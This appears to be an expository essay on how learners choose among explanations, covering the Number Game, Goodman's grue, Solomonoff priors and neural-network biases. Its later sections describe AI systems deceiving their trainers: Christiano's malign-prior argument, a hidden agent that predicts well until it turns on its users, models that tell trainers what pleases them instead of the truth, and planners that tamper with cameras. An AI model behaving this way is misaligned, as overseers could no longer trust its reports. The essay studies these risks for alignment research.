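# The Human Prior in Learning: Choosing among Explanations by What People Find Plausible

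## Why evidence alone cannot pick one explanation

The human prior is the weighting that people give to possible explanations before they look at the data. In statistics, a prior is any such weighting, whether or not a person holds it. The human prior reflects people's sense that some accounts of the world are plausible, others are far-fetched, and most are not worth considering. The idea draws on Bayesian statistics, the philosophy of induction, and the psychology of how people learn concepts from a few examples. It matters in artificial intelligence because a trained system has to extend what it learned to new cases, and many explanations that fit its training data equally well disagree about those cases.

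An explanation here can be a hypothesis, a model or a whole body of background claims, as long as someone who accepted it could work out what data to expect. We write Z for an explanation and D for the data.

### Four numbers and a hidden rule

Joshua Tenenbaum's *Rules and Similarity in Concept Learning* describes a guessing task later called the Number Game. A short computer program accepts some of the whole numbers from 1 to 100 and rejects the rest. A player sees a few numbers picked at random from the accepted ones and judges which others the program accepts. Suppose the player sees 16, 8, 2 and 64.

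Nearly everyone thinks of powers of two, but other rules also fit the four examples. The even numbers include all four, and so do the powers of two except 32. Tenenbaum gives a similar rule, the powers of two except 32 or 4, as an example of one that is logically possible but psychologically implausible. For the single example 16, *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (Ellis, 2023) lists strange rules such as "odds but also 16". In total, 2^96 (about 8 × 10^28) different sets of numbers between 1 and 100 contain the four examples, and any of them could be the rule.

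Some of these rules fit the examples better than others, as measured by their likelihood, which is the probability that a rule gives to the data. If n numbers satisfy a rule, and each example is drawn independently from them with equal chance, then each example has probability 1/n and a run of four has probability 1/n^4. Counting from 2 upwards, the range holds six powers of two (2, 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64), so "powers of two" has a likelihood of 1/6^4, or 1 in 1,296. "Even numbers" has fifty members, so its likelihood is 1 in 6,250,000. The ratio is (50/6)^4, or about 4,800 to 1 in favor of "powers of two". This matches the intuition that four random even numbers are unlikely to all be powers of two. Tenenbaum calls this the size principle: among rules that contain all the examples, smaller ones have higher likelihood, and their advantage grows exponentially with the number of examples.

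"Powers of two except 32" has only five members, so the same arithmetic gives it a likelihood of 1 in 625, which is (6/5)^4, or about 2, times that of "powers of two". Excluding 4 as well raises the ratio to about 5. No rule can have a higher likelihood than this last one, because it contains only the numbers the player has already seen. A learner who went by likelihood alone would memorise the examples and reject every new number.

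Treating all the sets as equally plausible at the start does not help either. Every set that contains 32 but not 87 has a matching set with 87 in place of 32. The two sets are the same size and include the same four examples, so they have the same likelihood. Across all 2^96 sets, 32 is therefore exactly as probable as 87. If 32 is the better guess, it must be because the sets are weighted unequally, and that weighting cannot come from the four numbers.

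### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule combines the weighting with the likelihood. Write P(Z) for the prior probability of an explanation, P(D | Z) for its likelihood, and P(Z | D) for its posterior, the weight it deserves once the data are in. Then

P(Z | D) = P(D | Z) × P(Z) / P(D)

The term P(D) is the same for every explanation and only makes the posteriors add up to one. For comparing explanations it drops out, and what remains is that the posterior is proportional to prior times likelihood. Logarithms turn the product into a sum:

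log P(Z | D) = log P(Z) + log P(D | Z) − log P(D)

In this form, each explanation has a plausibility score and a fit score. When the examples are independent, the fit score is a sum with one term per example, so it matters more as data accumulate, while the plausibility score stays the same.

Suppose, with invented figures, that a player considers only three rules. The player starts out thinking that "even numbers" is the most probable, "powers of two" is less probable, and "powers of two except 32" has a one in a thousand chance of being right.

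| Explanation | Members | Prior | Likelihood | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers | 50 | 0.700 | 1 in 6,250,000 | 0.0005 |
| Powers of two | 6 | 0.299 | 1 in 1,296 | 0.993 |
| Powers of two except 32 | 5 | 0.001 | 1 in 625 | 0.007 |

In base-2 logarithms, "powers of two" scores −1.74 for plausibility and −10.34 for fit, a total of −12.08. "Powers of two except 32" scores −9.97 and −9.29, a total of −19.25. The second explanation scores about one unit higher on fit but about eight units lower on plausibility.

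The explanation with the highest posterior is the maximum a posteriori choice, or MAP for short:

Z_MAP = the Z that maximises log P(Z) + log P(D | Z)

Committing to one explanation discards information. If the player had seen only the number 16, the same priors would make "powers of two" 78% probable and "even numbers" 22% probable. Someone who committed to the MAP choice, "powers of two", would then deny that the program accepts 10, while averaging over the explanations would give a 22% chance that it does. With four examples the two procedures nearly agree, because one explanation has almost all the probability.

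Enough data can also overturn a prior, at least in this game. A single draw of 32 would rule out "powers of two except 32", but each further draw that is not 32 multiplies the odds for that explanation by 6/5. After a little over thirty draws without a 32, it would overtake "powers of two" despite 299-to-1 odds against it.

### Likelihood, inductive bias and preference

In ordinary speech "likely" covers both the prior and the likelihood, so the two are easy to confuse. *Simulating Language 2*, Simon Kirby's lecture on word learning, has an example that separates them. A learner hears the made-up word "fep" applied to a Dalmatian, in a world of nine animals, six of them dogs and three of those Dalmatians. One such example has a probability of 1/3 if "fep" means Dalmatian and 1/6 if it means dog, a likelihood ratio of 2 to 1. Three examples, all Dalmatians, make the ratio 8 to 1. Now suppose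 the learner began with prior odds of 5 to 1 for "dog", because new words tend to name everyday categories. After one example "dog" still leads, by 5 to 2. After three, "Dalmatian" leads by 8 to 5, because the likelihood ratio has grown while the learner's prior belief about what words usually mean has stayed the same.

Likelihoods depend on assumptions about how the examples were chosen. The 4,800-to-1 lead of "powers of two" depends on the program's owner having drawn the examples from the accepted numbers. If someone had picked four numbers without regard to the rule and then asked the program about them, every rule that accepts all four would have a likelihood of 1, and "powers of two" would have no lead. So a learner needs a view about where the data came from as well as a prior, and two people with the same prior can still reach different conclusions if they disagree about the data's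 source.

Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one of several explanations that fit the evidence equally well. It is a broader notion than a prior, because a learner can have it without assigning weights to explanations. Tenenbaum's model of the Number Game considers only 5,083 sets of numbers. Nearly all are unbroken intervals, and about thirty are defined by mathematical properties such as being odd, prime or a multiple of ten. He compares the model with a simpler learner that picks the smallest of these sets containing all the examples. This learner has no prior over the sets, but it still generalises from 16, 8, 2 and 64 to 32 because sets such as "powers of two except 32" are not among those it considers. We can always describe such an omission as a prior of zero, but describing a bias as a prior is less natural when it comes from the order in which a learner tries explanations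 or the point at which it stops looking.

Preferences are different because they concern what someone wants to be true. A player who has bet that the program rejects 32 would hope the rule is "powers of two except 32", but the bet gives the player no reason to believe it.

### Green and grue

With enough draws, the data in the Number Game would have separated the rules. In a 1950s lecture, *The New Riddle of Induction*, the American philosopher Nelson Goodman described a kind of case in which no data that anyone could collect in time would separate the competing rules.

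Goodman starts from the ordinary idea that a generalisation gains support from its instances. A piece of copper that conducts electricity supports the claim that all copper does. But finding that one man in a room is a third son doesn't support the claim that all the men in the room are third sons. The two inferences have the same grammatical form, so something else must explain the difference. The next example shows that adding a few exceptions to the rule will not be enough to fix it.

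Suppose that every emerald examined so far is green, and let t be some future time. The word "grue" applies to things examined before t if they are green, and to all other things if they are blue. Every emerald examined so far is then grue as well as green, because it was examined before t and is green. Each observation that supports "all emeralds are green" can therefore also be described in a way that supports "all emeralds are grue". But the two generalisations conflict over any emerald first examined after t, which must be green according to the first and blue according to the second.

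In Bayesian terms, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1. Both explanations predict a green stone at every examination before t, so any number of emeralds examined by then leaves the odds between them at their prior value. Goodman defines "emeroses" as emeralds examined before t and roses examined later. All the emeroses in the record are grue, and generalizing from them would predict that roses will turn out blue. With a suitable choice of words, the same observations support any prediction about anything. Kirby gives an everyday example in which a child hears "doggy" and must somehow exclude the meaning "wet nose and waggable tail, but only until Scotland win the World Cup".

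We can use simplicity to choose between hypotheses that fit the evidence equally well only after settling which predicates are basic. "Grue" seems more contrived than "green" because its definition mentions a time and joins two colours with an "or", but Goodman showed that this depends on the vocabulary we start with. Let "bleen" apply to things examined before t if they are blue and to others if they are green. Someone who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" as basic words would have to define our "green" as "grue if examined before t, and otherwise bleen", and would find "green" the contrived word. Each vocabulary defines the other by the same formula, so a count of words or symbols favours whichever one the counter began with. The same is true of numbers. In a language with a single short word for the set 2, 4, 8, 16 and 64, "powers of two" would be defined as "that set, and also 32". Even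 a universal prior, which gives every computable prior at least some fixed fraction of weight, depends on a choice of programming language.

John Norton (2004), in *How the Formal Equivalence of Grue and Green Defeats What is New*, objects that the symmetry between green and grue is much rarer than Goodman suggests. It is perfect only if one rewrites the whole of science in grue-like terms, or imagines a world containing almost nothing but emeralds. In such cases, Norton argues, the two descriptions may well be two notations for the same facts. Similarly, in Newton's theory, adding a constant to the gravitational potential everywhere changes its values without changing how anything moves. In ordinary circumstances, further facts about the world distinguish green from grue, and an account of induction may use them. On Norton's view, the grue problem refutes only the crude rule that any regularity,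 in any vocabulary, will probably continue.

This seems right about working science, where nobody studies emeralds without background knowledge. But it mostly moves the choice of a prior to an earlier stage. Goodman had considered a similar proposal. Experience with iron and rubber suggests that samples of the same material agree in conductivity, which helps explain why we can infer the conductivity of one piece of copper from another. The same experience also fits the claim that things agree in conductivity whenever they are made of the same material or all lie on one desk. To reject that claim, one must already know which general claims their instances can support. Background knowledge enters a Bayesian calculation as part of the prior, and people acquired that knowledge by weighing other explanations earlier.

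### Two accounts of why people choose green

Goodman's own solution relies on the history of language. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Nelson Goodman* (2014), he observed that people have used "green" in far more past predictions than "grue", and he called a word with such a history entrenched. When two hypotheses conflict and have equally good records, Goodman favors the one whose predicates are better entrenched. A new word can inherit entrenchment from an older word it derives from.

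Goodman's appeal to entrenchment plausibly describes what people do. But entrenchment measures how often people have relied on a word, so the same rule would entitle a community that had always talked of grue to expect blue emeralds. Goodman accepted that the answer depends on the language people happen to have used, and he gave no reason to think the emeralds will in fact be green.

Willard Van Orman Quine looked to something older than language, the sense of similarity by which people group things into kinds. Two green emeralds strike us as more alike than a green one and a blue one, even if the green one and the blue one are both grue. In a passage reprinted in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), Quine calls this sense one of our "animal endowments" and presumes that natural selection produced it, insofar as it fits nature's regularities well enough for our simple predictions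 to succeed. Creatures that grouped things badly would have left fewer descendants.

Natural selection, though, can favor a sense of similarity only for what has worked in the past. Before t, an animal that grouped things by grue would have found the same food and fled the same predators as one that grouped them by green. The evolutionary story therefore supports our sense of similarity only if what worked before t goes on working afterwards, which was the point in dispute. There is also no obvious reason to trust a sense of similarity that worked for fruit and predators when we turn to chemistry, and Quine himself says that scientific standards of similarity move away from the immediate, animal ones.

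More recent work has tried to say what natural groupings have in common. *Conceptual Spaces Between Mind and World* (Scholz, 2025) examines Peter Gärdenfors's theory, which treats a concept as a region in a space where distance represents dissimilarity. On this theory, a natural concept is a convex region, meaning that if two points lie inside it, so does everything between them. In a space with axes for hue and time of examination, grue is not convex, because the line from an early green point to a late blue one passes through turquoise. But someone has to choose the axes, and grue would be convex in a space with grue and bleen along one of them. Scholz distinguishes two senses of "natural" that tend to be confused: what a mind can represent efficiently and what is objectively there. Convexity bears on the first. An account of the human prior may need only that sense, but an argument that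 the human prior leads to true beliefs also needs the second.

### Three senses of "human prior"

The phrase "the weighting people bring" can mean at least three things, and writers do not always say which one they mean.

The revealed prior is the weighting that best accounts for what people do. Ellis, for instance, adjusts the prior in a model of the Number Game until its predictions match players' ratings, without asking them what they find plausible. The stated prior is what people report when asked, whether as a probability, a ranking or a general principle. The endorsed prior is what they would settle on after thinking through the consequences and resolving the conflicts they found.

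In a 1947 letter quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Goodman says that he can tell for almost any predicate whether it supports predictions, but that he "can't frame any adequate definition" of what he is going by. His judgments about particular cases revealed a prior that he could not state.

Goodman also gave the standard account of what endorsement involves. People justify a rule of inference by showing that it agrees with the particular inferences they accept, and a particular inference by showing that it follows rules they accept. When the two conflict, people must revise one of them, aiming for a stable agreement. John Rawls later named this procedure reflective equilibrium. Goodman accepts that it is circular because he thinks there is no other kind of justification.

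The emerald example shows how a person's revealed, stated and endorsed priors can differ. A person expects the next emerald to be green, which reflects their revealed prior. Asked why, they say that simpler hypotheses are more probable. They then learn from the argument about grue and bleen that this principle, as stated, does not favour green. Almost everyone still expects a green emerald and amends the principle, perhaps to "simpler in terms of the qualities we can see", so the prior they now endorse differs from the one they first stated.

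Whales show the opposite adjustment, in which people kept the principle and changed the verdict. A whale looks and lives like a fish, and people long classed it as one. Goodman mentions in passing that we now accept a definition of "fish" that excludes whales, against common usage, because it is more useful for theory. A learner that copied the revealed prior of someone who had never heard of the definition would expect whales to have gills, unlike a learner that copied the endorsed prior.

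The choice of explanation also depends on whose prior is used. Kirby's lecture reproduces results from a study of word learning by Fei Xu and Tenenbaum, in which adults and preschool children chose the objects that a new word applied to. A Bayesian model's correlation with the adults' choices was 0.99 when its prior gave extra weight to everyday categories such as "dog", and 0.89 without that weight. The extra weight did not improve the model's match with the children's choices (0.89 with it, 0.91 without). Adults seem to favor everyday categories when they learn new words, a bias that small children may not yet have. Reflection may not lead everyone to the same rules either. Goodman allows that deductive logic may have several equally valid sets of rules, and he gives no reason to expect fewer for induction.

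## The priors that machines use by default, and the case against them

Machines that learn from data also favor some explanations over others that fit equally well. Their designers rarely write this prior down. It follows from their choice of programming language, network design or training method, and it need not resemble what people find plausible. Theoretical work usually starts with a prior meant to work for any data.

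### Universal priors

Suppose that the data arrive as a string of zeros and ones, and write x for any finite string. A prior Q gives each x a probability Q(x), the chance that the data begin with x, and Q is computable if a program can work these probabilities out. A prior P is universal if, for every computable prior Q, there is a constant c greater than zero such that

P(x) > c × Q(x) for all x

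The constant can depend on Q but not on the length of x.

A weighted average of the computable priors is a prior of this kind. Each prior on a list of them gets a positive weight, the weights add up to one, and P(x) is the weighted sum of their probabilities for x. For any Q on the list, P(x) is larger than Q's weight times Q(x), because the other terms in the sum are positive. Q's weight therefore serves as the constant c.

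The definition limits how badly P can predict. We can score a predictor by adding up −log2 of the probability it gave to each digit that actually came. A confident correct prediction then costs almost nothing, and a confident wrong one costs a lot. The total for P is −log2 P(x), and the definition implies

−log2 P(x) < −log2 Q(x) + log2(1/c)

In *Solomonoff Induction*, Sterkenburg (2026) derives a bound of this form that holds for every string. If c is 1/1,024, P never falls more than ten bits behind Q, however long the string is.

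In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed a version based on programs. Feed coin flips to a universal computer, meaning one that can run any program, and let P(x) be the chance that its output begins with x. The flips spell out a particular program of n bits with probability 2^−n, so short programs carry the most weight. (Strictly, these probabilities can add up to less than one, because some programs stop producing output.)

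No machine can use a universal prior exactly, and the argument for this goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any computable prior, a program can generate a string by computing the prior's prediction at each step and writing the digit with the lower probability. The prior loses at least one bit on every digit of this string, while another prior that gives the string probability 1 loses none, so the difference eventually exceeds any constant c.

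Two universal priors come to agree as data accumulate. If a computable process Q generates the data, the expected total loss of a universal prior P over the whole infinite string exceeds Q's by at most a fixed number of bits. The expected excess per digit must therefore shrink towards zero, so P's predictions approach Q's. Any other universal prior's predictions also approach Q's, so the two priors' predictions approach each other. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (Neth 2022) gives the corresponding result for Solomonoff's priors, which converge with probability one.

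Priors based on program length can disagree greatly about short strings if they use different programming languages. Neth's example is a run of ten zeros. In an ordinary language, a program that prints zeros forever is shorter than one that prints ten zeros and then ones. If it is 20 bits shorter, the odds between these two programs are about a million to 1 in favor of another zero. A language with different basic commands could make the switching program 20 bits shorter, and the odds would then be a million to 1 against another zero. Both programs fit the data so far, as with green and grue. An eleventh zero would refute the program that switches after ten, but some other language favors a program that switches after a million.

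Solomonoff's defenders usually answer that such differences stop mattering in the long run, and that computers can approximate the uncomputable prior. Neth argues that they cannot rely on both answers. By Putnam's argument, every computable approximation gives probability zero to some string that a program can generate. If two approximations do this for different strings, they are not guaranteed to converge, and more data may even drive them towards complete disagreement. Sterkenburg adds that any working prediction method counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's prior, given a suitable choice of universal computer and limits on running time. The advice to approximate a universal prior therefore excludes no working method, and designers still have to decide which biases a learner should have.

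### The prior implicit in a neural network

A neural network has many adjustable numbers, called parameters, and training changes them until the network's answers fit the data. Many settings of the parameters fit about equally well but give different answers on new cases. For example, a network trained on photographs of huskies in snow can learn to detect the snow instead of the dogs. The implicit prior is whatever makes training end at one of these settings rather than another.

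Part of it comes from the architecture, the pattern of connections, which makes some functions easy to express and others nearly impossible. The optimiser, the procedure that adjusts the parameters, also matters because it starts from a random setting and moves in small steps, so it reaches some solutions much more readily than others. Regularisation, a penalty that discourages extreme settings, has an exact Bayesian reading in its commonest form. Write w for the parameters and λ for the strength of the penalty. Training then minimises

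−log P(D | w) + λ × (sum of the squared parameters)

This is the same as maximising log P(w) + log P(D | w) when P(w) is a bell curve centred on zero for each parameter. It is the MAP rule again, but the prior is over parameter values, and nobody has a sense of which values are plausible, though people can judge the behaviour those values produce.

Researchers can measure part of this prior by setting a network's parameters at random many times and recording which function it computes each time. Sterkenburg describes such an experiment, published by Mingard and colleagues in 2025. Their networks computed Boolean functions, which take several yes-or-no inputs and return a yes or a no. With seven inputs there are 2^128 such functions, so an even weighting would give each a probability of about 1 in 3 × 10^38. Mingard and colleagues found that a function's probability instead roughly follows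 2^−K, where K estimates the complexity of the function's table of answers from how much a standard method, Lempel-Ziv compression, can shorten it. A function with a K of 20 would turn up about once in a million tries. The pattern held when the researchers drew the random parameters from different distributions.

These networks favor simple functions, as people do, but simplicity here is measured by Lempel-Ziv compression, which shortens a function's table of outputs by finding repeated stretches. It would save little or nothing on the first 128 binary digits of pi, which a mathematician can describe in a few words. Sterkenburg warns against taking the result as evidence that networks approximate some universal standard of simplicity, since any computable predictor favors whatever is short under some coding scheme. The result also comes from random sampling, which leaves out the optimiser's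 effect.

Grammar allows a comparison closer to human learning. To turn "The dog is barking" into a question, a learner could move either the first auxiliary verb or the main clause's auxiliary to the front. Both rules give "Is the dog barking?" They give different results for "The dog that can swim is barking", where moving the first auxiliary produces "Can the dog that swim is barking?" English speakers use the main-clause rule. *You Can't Fight in Here! This is BBS!* (Futrell and Mahowald, 2026) describes two experiments on this choice. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues found that recurrent networks, which read a sentence one word at a time, learned a rule based on word order. In 2025, Ahuja and colleagues used the same training data with a more realistic training objective, and their models learned the rule based on sentence structure.

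Changing the training objective while keeping the data fixed moved a network's bias towards the human one, although nobody had written down a prior. The experiments tested only one rule, and they compared networks with linguists' account of English rather than with people's answers to the same test items. Futrell and Mahowald think that language models learn real linguistic structure, but they also say that the models' internal analyses of sentences can be wrong and don't always generalise as people seem to.

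### Christiano's argument

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that the mismatch is a safety problem. This is not obvious. If neural networks are what works, then safe and unsafe systems will both use them, and a poor prior might just make all of them need more data. His argument has four steps:

1. The priors that machines use by default are worse than one that an intelligent agent could reach by reasoning.
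2. Under a default prior, the best explanation of a large body of data may therefore contain an agent that uses a better prior.
3. The answers to questions outside the data then depend on this agent, which may generalise badly, or turn against its users once nobody can check its predictions.
4. Designers should therefore give the system the right prior from the start, so that no agent inside it can do better.

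### Whether default priors are worse than reasoned ones

Christiano's main example of what reasoning can add to a prior is "I think, therefore I am". An agent that knew nothing about its surroundings could still consider only worlds that explain why it exists and in which its actions matter. This would rule out the overwhelming majority of programs and leave far more weight for the real world. The agent could also think about which ways of describing a world make sense, whereas Solomonoff's prior depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language.

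The starting prior may matter less than this if the natural abstraction view is right. On this view, the world has a structure that any capable learner will discover, so people and machines will end up with largely the same concepts. One argument for it comes from how toddlers learn words. An adult points at a cow and says "cow", and soon the toddler points at a different cow and says "cow?" To learn the word from one example, the toddler must already have sorted the world into a fairly small number of candidate meanings. If the toddler did this by finding real clusters in what it saw, a machine that saw the same things could find them too. Some evidence of convergence comes from Futrell and Mahowald, who report that networks with different architectures can arrive at similar representations and that vision networks show striking parallels with the visual system.

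Critics reply that many human concepts depend on human faculties. "Behind" implies a viewer with a position in space, "contaminate" implies someone with preferences about what is clean, and "salient" implies a mind that attends to some things and not others. Calling someone who drops things "butterfingers" relies on a talent for analogy. Defenders of natural abstraction concede that "edge" and "behind" may require vision, but not that they require a human brain. They point out that researchers found edge detectors early on when they looked inside image networks. They concede more for words that carry human values, though a machine might still learn those concepts in order to predict people.

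The toddler's success is also weaker evidence than it seems, because it fits a shared human prior as well as it fits a structure that every learner would find. Even if the number of possible concepts is enormous, a toddler and an adult can agree if they give most of their weight to the same few. Similarly, two people from Earth who had to find each other somewhere in the galaxy could manage with the words "the moon", because both would take them to mean Earth's moon. Evidence from language models cannot easily show which explanation is right, because the models learn from text that people wrote and could have picked up human concepts from it.

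### Whether the best explanation would contain an agent

Christiano illustrates how one prior can contain another with a wasteful programming language, in which a program must repeat every character ten times to do anything interesting. The prior based on this language is still universal. Suppose, with invented figures, that a good explanation of the data takes 1,000 bits in a sensible language and 10,000 when written directly in the wasteful one. Another program could start with an interpreter for the sensible language, which takes 2,000 bits (200 repeated ten times), followed by the original 1,000 bits, which need no repetition. This program is 3,000 bits long, so the prior gives it 2^7,000 times the weight of the direct one. The best explanation under the wasteful prior therefore starts by setting up a better prior, the one based on the sensible language.

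Christiano further claims that the most compact source of a really good prior may be an agent that thinks about what to expect. Unlike an interpreter, such an agent has aims. The agent provides the shorter explanation if the bits needed to specify it, plus the bits it needs to account for the data, total fewer than the bits needed to explain the data directly.

He first made this argument in a 2016 blog post about the literal universal prior, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Xu, 2020) later filled in the details. Some short programs describe simple universes in which life evolves and builds a civilisation. Its members might care about what happens in other universes and suspect that decision-makers there rely on the universal prior. They could then simulate those decision-makers' observations and broadcast them. A program that runs the civilisation's universe and outputs the broadcast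 would be one explanation of the decision-makers' data. It would predict correctly until an important moment, when the civilisation would broadcast something false to serve its own ends.

In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter dispute how much weight such an explanation would get. They point out that the civilisation has to choose which worlds to simulate, presumably important ones that it can exploit. A simpler explanation would draw the data from the same range of worlds and leave the civilisation out. Christiano's post stressed how many bits it takes to say where in a universe the observations come from, but Cohen and Hutter think this gives the civilisation no advantage, because it has to pick out that location too. They also argue that if broadcasts by hidden beings were the simplest account of our observations, we ought to believe it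 ourselves.

Wyeth (2025) once thought much the same, but gives a reason to doubt that last point in *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument*. Solomonoff's prior doesn't include the assumption that the predictor is part of the world it predicts. Under the prior, the observations could as easily come from the inside of a star, so extra bits are needed to specify that they come from a robot's sensors. A civilisation that only cares about decision-makers has already narrowed the search to places with intelligent life. We know that we are part of the world, so we have reason to give the broadcasts less weight than the prior does.

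Much therefore depends on whether it takes fewer bits to define an important, inhabited place directly or to describe a simple universe in which intelligence evolves. Wyeth acknowledges that a short direct definition of intelligence would make the civilisation unnecessary. The story also requires a universe that is simple, produces life fairly early, has a great deal of computing power, and contains beings who care about influencing other universes in this way. The explanation loses weight each time an important moment passes without interference. Wyeth guesses that the universal prior is probably not malign in practice.

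*Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument* (nostalgebraist, 2024) raises a different objection: no being in a computable universe can calculate the universal prior or simulate anyone who uses it exactly. Such beings could at most study a practical substitute, which would favor programs that run quickly and give little weight to one that must simulate a whole universe before it predicts anything. So the only prior the civilisation could influence is one it can't calculate, and it couldn't work out what influence it wanted. A commenter replied that steering a process often takes much less than reproducing it. For example, one of ten experts advising a government can guess whom the government will trust, and act on that guess, without recruiting ten experts to rehearse with.

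We could also make the prior computable by considering only programs below a certain length and running time. A commenter on Wyeth's post defends this version by pointing out that total prediction error is still limited. But that limit still allows an agent to make a few very bad predictions at moments of its choosing. If the total loss can be at most 100 bits, the agent could give the truth a probability of one in a million five times, losing about 20 bits each time.

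The dispute over simulated universes has little bearing on neural networks, which could not simulate a universe. For networks, the second step of Christiano's argument requires only that training produce an internal process that makes predictions by reasoning and has aims of its own. Sceptics reply that the known bias of networks towards simple functions gives no reason to expect aims that conflict with ours. Cohen and Hutter report that Christiano considers the 2016 argument possibly, rather than probably, correct for the AI systems people will end up building.

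### Answers that nobody can check

A model can generalise badly without a hostile agent being involved. Christiano calls a fact accessible if people can check it, or if the simplest model that reports the checkable facts correctly also reports this one correctly. Other facts are inaccessible, even when a model has in some sense computed them. Suppose a model is trained to predict what Alice will say next. Its trainers can compare the predictions with what she says. To predict well, the model may have to represent what Alice is thinking, but its training has given it no way to report those thoughts, and nobody can observe them to check.

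The trainers could ask about Alice's thoughts anyway and reward answers that sound plausible and agree with one another. A model could earn the reward by translating its representation of her thoughts into English. It could also earn it by responding to "Is Alice happy?" with whichever answer it predicts the trainers will rate highest. A model that is good at predicting people can predict its trainers too, so this may need very little new machinery, while translation may need a lot. Translation also has no advantage in ratings. Both policies give the true answer when it earns the highest rating, but when the trainers are mistaken, only predicting their ratings gets full marks.

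As with grue, the choice then depends on the prior, not the data. Suppose translation took 500 extra bits and replacing the question took 50 (these figures are also invented). A simplicity prior would then favor the policy of pleasing the trainers by 2^450 to 1, and no number of rated answers would reverse the odds.

A policy's simplicity here depends on how much must be added to a model that already predicts well, and nobody knows how large a translator for honest answers would be. Honest answering may therefore not be the simpler policy, even though it is simpler to state in English. A stronger argument for expecting honesty is that a weak model predicts its trainers poorly, so honest answers might score higher early in training and the model might continue to give them. Christiano considers using a model at one stage of training to check the slightly later one, but says it is unclear how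 to make this work.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) describe a more practical form of the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*. A model predicts what cameras will show, and a planner chooses actions for which the predicted footage looks good. Some plans tamper with the cameras so that they show happy people whatever is really happening. The model may represent the tampering, but the people judging the plan see only the predicted footage.

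Avoiding such questions would put people at a disadvantage. Christiano imagines a company that makes every decision by testing its effect on easily measured outcomes. Things it could not measure, such as the quality of its code and the goodwill of its customers, would deteriorate. People who could ask AI systems only checkable questions would be in a similar position. They might lose out to systems that pursued simpler goals using everything they had learned.

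The more alarming possibility is that an agent inside the system predicts well only because doing so currently serves some unrelated goal. Its predictions would be excellent for as long as people checked them, so no one could use the training data to tell it from an honest predictor. Cohen and Hutter answer a version of this worry about networks that learn to imitate people. They argue that such an agent would have no reason to think of itself as living in a world that continues after its current computation, because nothing in its task depends on what happens later. They also doubt that it would survive training. Some part of the network must compute what a person would do, and during training the agent's only useful act is to approve the result. A fixed connection could do that equally well, so training would tend to repurpose the agent's part of the network for something more useful.

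They do not consider this argument conclusive. It is most convincing when the agent only supervises another part of the network that makes the predictions. In Christiano's argument, the network contains the agent because the agent's own reasoning produces better predictions, and a fixed connection could not replace that reasoning. The agent would still need some idea of when people were checking.

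### Starting with the right prior

Christiano considered many ways to contain the consequences of a bad prior before he came to prefer replacing it. He argues that a system with a poor prior is unstable because training keeps rewarding any internal process that has a better one. If the system's prior were already as good as its computing power allowed, an agent inside it could gain nothing by substituting another. The same reasoning explains why it seems absurd to conclude that the world is some reasoner's dream, since that reasoner's prior would have to favor the real world more than the right prior does.

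This cannot be true for every possible set of data. By Putnam's argument, for any computable prior there is a string on which some rival outpredicts it without limit. So "right" has to mean that nothing inside the system predictably does better, judged by the prior that people would endorse on reflection. This standard does not give a prior an absolute justification, and on a common Bayesian view summarised by Sterkenburg, no prior has one.

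Some readers of the argument doubt that a new prior is needed. If researchers find reliable ways to keep agents inside a network from pursuing their own goals, those methods might also remove the danger of a bad prior, and ordinary training is likely to take fewer resources than a replacement for it. The problem of inaccessible facts would remain, because a model can learn to please its trainers without containing a hostile agent. Christiano proposes to remedy this by choosing explanations by how plausible people find them and how well they fit the data, although people can find a pleasing falsehood plausible too. To do this, a machine needs a way to work out how plausible people would find an explanation they have not yet considered.

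## Writing a human prior as a formula

A formula can score explanations that nobody has thought of yet. To write one, a researcher chooses a kind of explanation, such as rules or curves, and assigns a probability to each possible one. Cognitive scientists have written such formulas for concepts, the structure of whole domains, and the relations between quantities.

### Grammars for concepts

The language of thought is a hypothesised inner language in which people build complex concepts from simpler ones. Modellers write it as a grammar, a set of rules for building expressions, and give each rule a probability. Here is a toy grammar for concepts about coloured shapes, in which C marks a place still to fill:

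1. C → red
2. C → square
3. C → not C
4. C → (C and C)

Start with a single C and replace it using one of the rules, each with probability 1/4. Do the same with every new C until none is left. If building an expression takes n steps, its prior is the product of the probabilities of the rules used:

P(Z) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

"Red and not square" takes four steps (and, red, not, square), so its prior is (1/4)^4, or 1 in 256. "Red or square but not both" takes more steps because the grammar has no word for it. Its shortest version is "not (not red and not square) and not (red and square)", which takes eleven steps and has a prior of about 1 in 4.2 million. The first concept is 16,384 times as probable as the second.

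Now add a fifth rule, C → (C xor C), where "xor" means "one or the other but not both", and give all five rules a probability of 1/5. "Red and not square" still takes four steps, so its prior is 1 in 625. "Red xor square" takes only three, and its prior is 1 in 125. It was by far the less probable concept, and it is now five times as probable as the other. (A concept's full prior adds up all the expressions that mean the same thing, which changes these figures but not the order.)

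Noah Goodman, Tenenbaum and colleagues (2008), in *A Rational Analysis of Rule-based Concept Learning*, used a larger grammar of this kind. (Noah Goodman is a cognitive scientist, not the philosopher who invented "grue".) They saw no principled way to set the rule probabilities, so they averaged over all possible values. Averaging makes a rule more probable once an expression has already used it. In one of their examples, a definition that mentions the same feature twice is nearly three times as probable as one that mentions two different features. This fits the finding that people learn a concept more easily when they need to attend to only a few features.

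One test case has nine objects with four yes-or-no features. A one-feature rule sorts seven of the objects correctly, and a definition with four conditions sorts all nine, but the longer definition has a prior tens of thousands of times lower. The model allows for mislabelled examples by multiplying a rule's likelihood by e^−b for each object it gets wrong. With b = 1, the short rule's two errors divide its likelihood by about 7, and it is still more probable than the longer definition. With b = 6, they divide it by about 160,000, and the longer definition becomes more probable. So whether a learner keeps a simple rule depends on how many errors the learner expects in the data, as well as on the prior.

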